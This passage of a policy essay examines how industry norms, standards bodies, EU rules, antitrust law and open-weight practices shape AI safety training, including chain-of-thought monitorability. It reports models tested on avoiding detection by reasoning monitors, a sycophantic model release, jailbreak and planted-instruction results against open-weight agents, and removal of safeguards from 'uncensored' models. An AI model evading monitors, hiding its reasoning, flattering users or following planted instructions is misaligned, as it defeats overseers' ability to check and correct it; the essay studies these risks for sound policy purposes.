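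OpenAI had a serious defence. The worst results came from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine, so better test scores can't fully make up for losing that check.

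Some news reports attributed part of the change to a design that lets Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, the appeal of cheaper designs is already affecting released models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure drew heavy scrutiny, including from a US senator, and conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

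### Forbidding a method or requiring a result

An industry norm could forbid any reward that depends on the chain of thought. Alternatively, it could let developers train as they like but require the finished model to pass a test. For example, a monitor reading the model's reasoning might have to catch a stated share of its misbehaviour.

The method rule is easier to check for someone inside the company, but nobody outside can check it. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of recorded attempts and seeing whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward code is using the reasoning. An engineer can automate this check and run it before expensive training begins. An embedded evaluator with access to the code could do the same to verify a conditional pledge.

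Outsiders can check a result rule more easily, provided they can see the raw reasoning. They don't need to know how the developer calculated its rewards. The test can also reveal a loss of monitorability whatever the cause, which matters because a lab can lose monitorability without breaking the method rule. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned partly from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewarding good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning that comes before those answers. Redwood Research thinks these influences may well matter more than OpenAI's small accident, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on the ban.

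But a result rule needs an agreed monitorability test and a pass mark, and neither exists. It also gives developers a reason to train the model to pass. If a developer rewarded reasoning that scored well on the test, it would again be rewarding reasoning for looking good, and the score would become a poor measure of monitorability. A result rule therefore works only if the developer also follows something like the method rule.

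The result rule is also easier to argue away, because the developer learns the result only after paying for much or all of the training, when a failing score means delaying or discarding the product. It can then reply that the test is artificial, the pass mark was arbitrary, or the model is safer in other ways. OpenAI made versions of the first and last arguments about Astra, although it had no required score to meet. A method rule applies before the developer spends the money, when obeying it may only mean changing some code. But if a breach is discovered only after training, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer has the same reasons to keep the model.

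Developers can still find reasons not to follow a method rule before training starts, particularly if the rule begins "all else equal". Hilton expected labs to "blow past" a ban on optimising the chain of thought as soon as optimising it became substantially useful, and thought Korbak and colleagues were right to avoid a ban. Kokotajlo replied that a ban can be worth defending even if it eventually fails. Hilton's prediction remains largely untested, because the known breaches were accidents and no lab has announced that it rewards the reasoning to gain a competitive advantage.

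A developer can make both rules harder to evade by deciding early what it would accept. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish how they will trade performance against monitorability, and what evidence would show that a new design is acceptable. Outside experts would review the evidence about every six months, including for research prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. Companies would also report the longest computation each design can carry out without a readable intermediate step, which they can work out from the design itself. Redwood includes prototypes partly because abandoning an unsuitable design costs a company less early in its research than after it has built a flagship model around it.

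## What standards bodies can and cannot get companies to do

The norm against rewarding a model's written reasoning has no agreed test, and outsiders can't easily check which companies follow it. A standards body could address both problems, since such bodies define what a practice requires and some also approve the auditors who inspect companies. Most can't force anyone to comply, so they influence companies mainly by changing what a company gains or loses by following the standard.

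### How a standard changes incentives

A standard defines what counts as compliance. The White House commitments of 2023 did not specify how much red-teaming was enough, but a training standard could be more exact. It might require that the reward code never receives the chain of thought, and that the developer inspects 100 random episodes before every large training run. An auditor with the right access could then determine whether the developer had met each requirement.

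Once a standard exists, others can hold companies to it. A hospital can require it in a contract, an insurer can charge uncertified companies more, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that courts are less certain how to determine liability without common standards.

In the original five-developer example, a developer needs an extra reward of more than 2 to adopt alone. Suppose a certificate brings in contracts worth 1, lowers the insurance premium by 0.7 and reduces expected legal damages by 0.5. None of these is enough by itself, but together they add up to 2.2, so a developer that adopts alone gains 0.2.

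Certificates can also reassure each adopter that the others are adopting. In the version of the example where everyone gets 5 only if all five developers adopt, a developer that thinks each of the other four is 80% likely to adopt should expect to lose about 1 by adopting. If certificates raise that estimate to 95%, the developer should expect to gain about 1.

Both effects depend on the certificate covering the costly practice itself. If an auditor checks only that the developer has a written policy and someone in charge of it, the developer can gain the 2.2 without incurring the constraint's cost of 3. Buyers would then be rewarding the developer for having a policy, and the developer would have no more reason to adopt the constraint than before.

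### The Frontier Model Forum and ISO/IEC 42001

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing, safety frameworks and similar subjects. Its brief on reasoning comes closest to a training rule, but the words "all else equal" weaken it. The Forum doesn't certify its members, and a company that ignores its guidance loses little except goodwill. The Forum is useful mainly because it lets safety staff at rival companies compare methods, which makes those methods easier to adopt.

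The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a more formal standard for managing AI, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, keeps records, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The standard covers training data, but mostly by requiring the organisation to define and document its own requirements for the data's quality and origin. Two labs could therefore both be certified even if only one had removed weapons research from its training data.

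Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have had some of their AI services certified. No law penalises a company for not being certified, but it may lose customers who ask for the certificate.

Good management still matters for training. When Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to its reward code, Redwood Research guessed that nobody was responsible for checking every training task. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to make companies assign such responsibilities. Yet Anthropic had been certified for about a year when it released Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with the larger error. Either the certified processes didn't cover that part of training or they failed to catch the error.

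### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way for companies that provide general-purpose models to fulfil their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and signing is voluntary, but companies that decline don't get the legal certainty it offers, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

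According to the law firm Kennedys, the safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable, complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and keep monitoring the risks. They must also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

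The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse some requests as examples of safety measures. A company can use other measures instead, such as filters around the finished model, if they make the risk acceptable.

One of the chapter's principles could have more effect on training than these examples. Under it, signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. If a lab published a safety training method that barely reduced performance, the AI Office could ask other signatories why they were using a worse one. That would press companies to adopt the method in a way that publication alone does not. A company could still argue that a method that worked for a rival is not the state of the art for its own models,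 as the differing results at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* counted about 26 in August 2025. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the list doesn't show whether any did. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make leading Chinese open-weight models, aren't on the list either.

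A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to explain how its own measures meet the legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi adds that signatories could expect smaller fines. Refusing therefore mostly means more staff time and closer inspection, which Meta was willing to accept. Meta did join the Frontier Model Forum, which requires much less of its members.

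Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

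On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable for enforcing a rule about training, since few people outside a company see its reward code.

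The office has little capacity for such inspections. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A company that expects no inspection has less reason to adopt a costly constraint, however large the possible fine.

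### What happened in the chemical industry

AI standards are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but standards in older industries have longer records. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to take part and work towards meeting codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the early years, the association didn't require outside audits or publicly expel members for falling short.

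King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that plants must report to the US government by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms with worse records were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the changes it requires.

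The firms chose whether to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that membership made them worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They estimated that from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from air pollution falls on the neighbours. If that is right, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest and failed where most of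 the benefit would have gone to others.

A coding model that deletes a customer's files might be the AI equivalent of an accident at a company's own plant, while a model that helps a stranger build a weapon might be the equivalent of air pollution. A standard without penalties would be more likely to get developers to adopt training constraints that prevent the first kind of harm.

### Filtering forged addresses on the internet

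Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, which an attacker can forge. The attacker can send requests that appear to come from a victim, so that other computers flood the victim with replies. A network operator can stop its customers from doing this by dropping outgoing packets whose source addresses don't belong to its network. This filtering takes staff time and risks blocking legitimate traffic, but it protects people on other networks. Internet engineers formally recommended it in 2000.

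*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) measured how many networks follow the advice to block outgoing packets with forged source addresses. Volunteers installed a program called Spoofer, which tried to send such packets from whatever network they were using. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the independently run networks tested let some of them out. The researchers also contacted operators and confirmed repairs in 352 blocks of addresses, but about ten times as many still let forged packets out. Since volunteers chose where to run the program, the tested networks may not represent the whole internet.

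Most of the tested networks did filter, even though they received few of the benefits. Adoption by three-quarters would be a considerable success against a danger that grows in proportion to the number of careless developers. It is much less reassuring when an attacker needs only one gap, since they can use a network that doesn't filter.

Incentives don't explain everything. At least two-thirds of the networks failed to block incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal, even though blocking them protects the operator's own network. Operators may not have known about the problem or may have had more urgent work. An AI lab could likewise neglect a training check that would benefit it, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's accidents with the chain of thought suggest.

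Some operators have joined MANRS, an industry programme whose members agree to follow norms for secure routing. Luckie and colleagues found no evidence that members were more likely than other networks to filter forged addresses. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that members were more likely to follow two other practices, with over 95% registering their addresses properly and over 83% meeting the requirement to drop invalid routing information. Researchers can check both practices from public data, whereas testing whether a network filters forged addresses usually requires a volunteer inside it. The difference in compliance may have other causes, but it fits the pattern in AI promises, where companies have a better record on disclosures than on work nobody can see.

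Compliance is harder to check in AI training than in either of these cases. Chemical plants have to report their emissions, and Spoofer can test a network in minutes, but no public database records which behaviours a lab rewarded. Safety training also changes within months, whereas address filtering has changed little in two decades. Anthropic found that chat-based examples no longer sufficed once its models worked as agents, so a standard that prescribed such examples would have become outdated.

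Only a few labs build the most advanced models, so they can agree on a standard and watch each other more easily than the tens of thousands of organisations that run networks can. The comparison also leaves out this advantage, which disappears once the standard has to cover everyone who retrains a model.

### When an agreement about training may be unlawful

Competition law limits what rivals can agree to do, even when their reasons are good. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

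Sharing a method for testing or filtering data is usually one of the safer forms of cooperation under antitrust law, because each lab still decides how to train. An agreement not to use customers' votes as a reward is riskier, because a court could regard it as a promise among rivals not to compete on something customers like. A joint pause is riskier still, since it could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's charter could raise this problem if OpenAI ever agreed with a rival to stop competing and help that rival.

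The legal risk of an agreement therefore tends to rise with the commercial sacrifice it requires. Labs most need an agreement when a constraint makes their products less attractive to customers, which is also when a court is most likely to object.

A safety rationale doesn't automatically protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Labs defending a shared training standard would do better to argue that it makes products more reliable or easier to compare than to argue that competition makes AI dangerous.

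Felstead is mainly concerned that uncertainty deters labs from agreements that would probably be lawful. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may have been one reason. The US government added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when it withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

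Felstead proposes several safe harbours, meaning rules that protect specified conduct from antitrust claims or reduce the penalties:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees qualifying joint research a judgment under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add a narrow, temporary exception for responding to a specific danger.
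- It could copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines that cover AI safety research.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, which the law already allows.

The first of these matters most for costly constraints, because protection for sharing information would help labs learn from each other's training methods but wouldn't protect an agreement to use them.

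Labs may not need an antitrust exemption. A lab that decides on its own to adopt a published standard hasn't necessarily agreed to anything with its rivals. Standards bodies in other industries work under ordinary antitrust law, and Felstead accepts that most safety collaborations might survive a challenge. An exemption could also protect a standard that mainly shuts out competitors.

Companies can use safety standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where they defeated a proposal to allow plastic conduit, 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit maker immunity from antitrust law. If Congress had exempted safety standards from that law altogether, the plastic conduit maker would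 have had no remedy under it.

For most training standards, new guidelines and advance reviews therefore look like a better first step than an exemption. They would remove much of the uncertainty and still let courts punish abuse. A joint promise among companies to give up something customers value may still need a law, particularly if it takes effect only when every major rival signs.

### A self-regulatory body for frontier AI

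In the United States, a private body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. He hoped it would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

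Hassabis suggested that labs first submit their models voluntarily for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the body would also encourage labs to publish descriptions of their models, protect the models from theft and fund safety research. These measures are more like the White House commitments than a training constraint. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that if tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown, the kind of agreement that most needs legal protection.

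In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a standards body that would examine training directly. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Inspectors would audit how members select data, train their models, and monitor them after release. A government supervisor would approve all rules. It could also demand a new rule by a deadline and write one itself if the industry's proposal was inadequate. Congress would create an antitrust exception for coordinating on safety.

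The three labs most involved have since planned something weaker. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 without government oversight, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

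| | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's design | The labs' planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | Oversees the body | Approves rules and can write its own | None |
| Membership | Voluntary testing at first, possibly compulsory later | Compulsory above a computing threshold | Not settled |
| Main work | Testing models before release | Auditing data, training, testing and monitoring | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
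| Penalty | Possible loss of the US market | From extra tests to fines and suspension | Not set out |

According to Li Jia's 2026 report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the authority would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could make vague promises easier to check, but it wouldn't add a training rule where no lab had promised one. The authority's scheme for certifying auditors could have more effect, because the companies in the White House accord must all hire an auditor. If certified auditors had to know how to inspect reward code, labs could at least verify compliance with a training constraint once they agreed on it.

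A compulsory body with penalties could solve the collective-action problem that a voluntary one can't. In the five-developer example, a fine of more than 2 makes adoption worthwhile if every violator is caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4. FINRA's record is a warning that enforcement can fall short. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. A consulting firm also found at least 13 brokers that it thought FINRA should have labelled high-risk in the first year of the scheme, when FINRA labelled none.

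Critics of industry control object not only that companies would write lenient rules, but also that the largest ones would write strict rules that suit themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He questioned who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, though he didn't object to guardrails in general.

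Both sides in that dispute have money at stake, so we can't tell who is right from their motives. A company can sincerely propose a safety rule that also favours it. Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates suggested that a uniform policy on refusals could shift the market towards closed labs, whatever its effect on safety. A lab that already filtered its pretraining data might support requiring rivals to do the same, but oppose a rule against a training reward it relied on.

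Thomas tries to use these rivalries to get rules enforced. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member will usually want it enforced. To stop any one company from shaping the rules, the members would jointly elect the industry's board representatives, and independent board members would outnumber those representatives by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public members and 10 from the industry, which suggests that a majority of outsiders doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. The supervisor's power to write rules is probably the more important safeguard, if the supervisor has experts who understand training.

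Some critics want government to do the job from the start. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that government agencies define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, with independent examiners working inside the companies. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for a voluntary system but called for a clear roadmap to a compulsory one. Thomas replies that Congress has never given an ordinary regulator the pay and flexibility to hire leading AI engineers, who he expects would each cost about $1 million a year.

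Companies outside the founding group may have little influence on any of these bodies. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to be among the first whose models the new authority assesses. In Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules but have no vote in the industry body. They would also have to declare, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards. This would constrain how downstream developers train models, but inspectors could enforce it only against developers they had identified.

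## Open-weight developers and the people who retrain their models

Most people who retrain open-weight models are anonymous, so no inspector can reach them. When a lab publishes its weights, these people decide whether its safety training lasts.

### When other people can undo the training

According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, other people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning. They can also switch off any filter the lab supplies with the model, and the lab can't see what they do with it. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because existing copies would keep working.

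Safety training still does some good in copies that nobody alters. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on the released model gets the model's refusals without having to train them in, and has little reason to remove them. Protection against people who want the model to do harm may not last, since they can alter it themselves or download a copy that somebody else has altered. The lab pays the whole cost of the training whether or not the protection lasts.

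One altered copy is enough, so the number of people who might make one matters a great deal. The security company 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face that had published models with their safeguards removed (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). If 1,055 people could each alter a new model, and each was 99.9% likely to leave it alone, the chance that at least one would alter it would still be about 65%.

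Most people who remove a model's safety training go to that trouble because they prefer the result. They aren't free riding in the usual sense, like a lab that saves money by skipping the training. A certificate or a promise from rivals gives them no reason to stop. For deliberate misuse, agreement among developers matters less than how hard the original lab makes it to remove the training.

### Altered models on public hubs

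Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which other accounts had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, covered 8,608 uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) began with 17,104 models, mostly from searches for terms such as "uncensored". The totals differ because the researchers used different search terms and definitions, and because one original can have many copies.

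These figures are inexact because 10a Labs had a language model sort the search results without having people check its decisions, and didn't search Chinese hubs such as ModelScope. About 41% of the models it found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, so the counts are a poor measure of how many people have a truly dangerous model. The company also found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as plainly malicious. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

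Before November 2025, producers published about 89 new originals a month. After someone released a tool that automated the process, the average rose to about 338.

### What the leading open-weight labs report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different developer. They recorded how much space each report gave to choosing training data for safety.

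| Space given to safety in choosing data | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, also called Zhipu), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B |

Some of these passages concern later fine-tuning rather than the pretraining data. No report mentioned training meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after being retrained for harm. The audit covers only what developers report, and they may do more than that. Another audit, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), found that developers who release their data and code as well as their weights disclose more about pretraining. This is partly true by definition, because the audit used the availability of such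 material both to group the releases and to score them.

OpenAI's tests are the most thorough safety work that any lab has published with an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues report that the filter was ineffective. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on the model's limited ability rather than on lasting safeguards, and that argument gets weaker with each more capable release.

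Chinese labs now make many of the leading open-weight models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about them. Like the Seoul commitments, these promises leave the choice of training data and rewards to each company.

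In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models it had tested, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so open weights alone probably don't explain the gap.

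Later results are more mixed. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models and would help develop cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in a joint British and American evaluation. CAISI published results on the capabilities of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but none on their safeguards against misuse.

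CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The 94% figure is still hard to dismiss, though it describes one jailbreak and one generation of models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a much narrower test, found a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 closed ones when the models controlled a robotic health attendant. The models' ages and sizes may explain part of that difference.

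These figures also describe the models as released. A company that uses a higher-scoring model unchanged is better protected, but someone running the model on their own computer can still get around its safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, because anyone who alters the model then has to teach it the subject instead of just removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about dual-use biology from the pretraining data.

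The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. One filter combined a keyword list with a classifier. A stricter one dropped every document containing at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. The researchers then compared the filtered models with models that had learned the material and afterwards received one of the best available safety treatments.

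When the researchers retrained all the models on biology papers, the filtered models resisted learning the filtered-out material for more than ten times as long as models given the best treatments after pretraining. They also still lacked that knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid the later treatment. The second result matters because downstream developers often weaken safeguards by accident. They would inherit the filter's protection without paying for it or having to decide anything.

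The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to about $7,200. Retraining a filtered model doesn't take a prohibitive amount of computing either. O'Brien and colleagues' attempts took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect good training material to be scarcer than computing. The relatively harmless set of biology papers and test questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

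Filtering training data seems to limit what a model knows but not how it behaves. A model can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read about, but it can be rude, or agree to a harmful request, without any special knowledge. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A lab therefore can't use a filter to make refusals or honesty permanent.

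Later experiments have tried to improve on the method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

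*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data, but also used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone, with almost no loss in general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. On medical test questions, DETER's advantage over word-by-word filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

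In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) cast more doubt on the original result. They retrained O'Brien and colleagues' own models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse, depending on how they prepared the models beforehand. They also proved that the absence of information from a released model cannot by itself guarantee that relearning will be slow. Their runs were far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' longest ones, so the results don't rule out a benefit from filtering, but they do show that a developer shouldn't advertise a filtered model as safe to release just because it resisted one set of attacks.

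Filtering is one of the few training constraints that have spread without an authority requiring them. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety, which makes sense because it takes so little computing. Outsiders know much less about how well the labs do it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several labs mentioned filtering, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how it had checked the result. The main sacrifice may be commercial, since a model that knows less virology is less useful to vaccine researchers.

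### Cards, licences, hubs and defaults

Open-source developers already follow many norms that nobody enforces, and publishing a model card is one of the most common. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Developers most often filled in the section on training and usually left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

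Hugging Face displays the card on the model's page, and its training software can draft one with the training settings filled in. That probably helps explain why the training section is the fullest. A good card may also attract users. When the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, weekly downloads tended to rise. Developers can use a card to report that they followed a training constraint, but writing a card doesn't make them follow it.

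Licences with use restrictions have also spread widely. They let anyone use a model except for listed purposes, such as harassment or giving medical advice without a professional. McDuff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, estimated that about 40,000 repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. The licensed models included Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers can adopt a licence by copying its text, and the terms commonly require anyone who publishes a modified version to pass the restrictions on, so one popular model can account for many adoptions.

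The number of licences doesn't show how many people obey them. A licence can restrain a company that employs lawyers and has assets to lose, but it does little to restrain an anonymous hobbyist. Some developers do expect large users to comply when money is at stake. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could use similar terms to forbid its biggest customers from removing safeguards, although those customers are probably not the main danger.

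Hubs can act against anyone who uses them, whether or not they have signed anything. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, because there are so many. The task is easier in one respect, because just three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. But other people's copies survive, and a hub can't delete files from anyone's computer. Removing models makes them harder to find, which may deter casual users more than determined ones.

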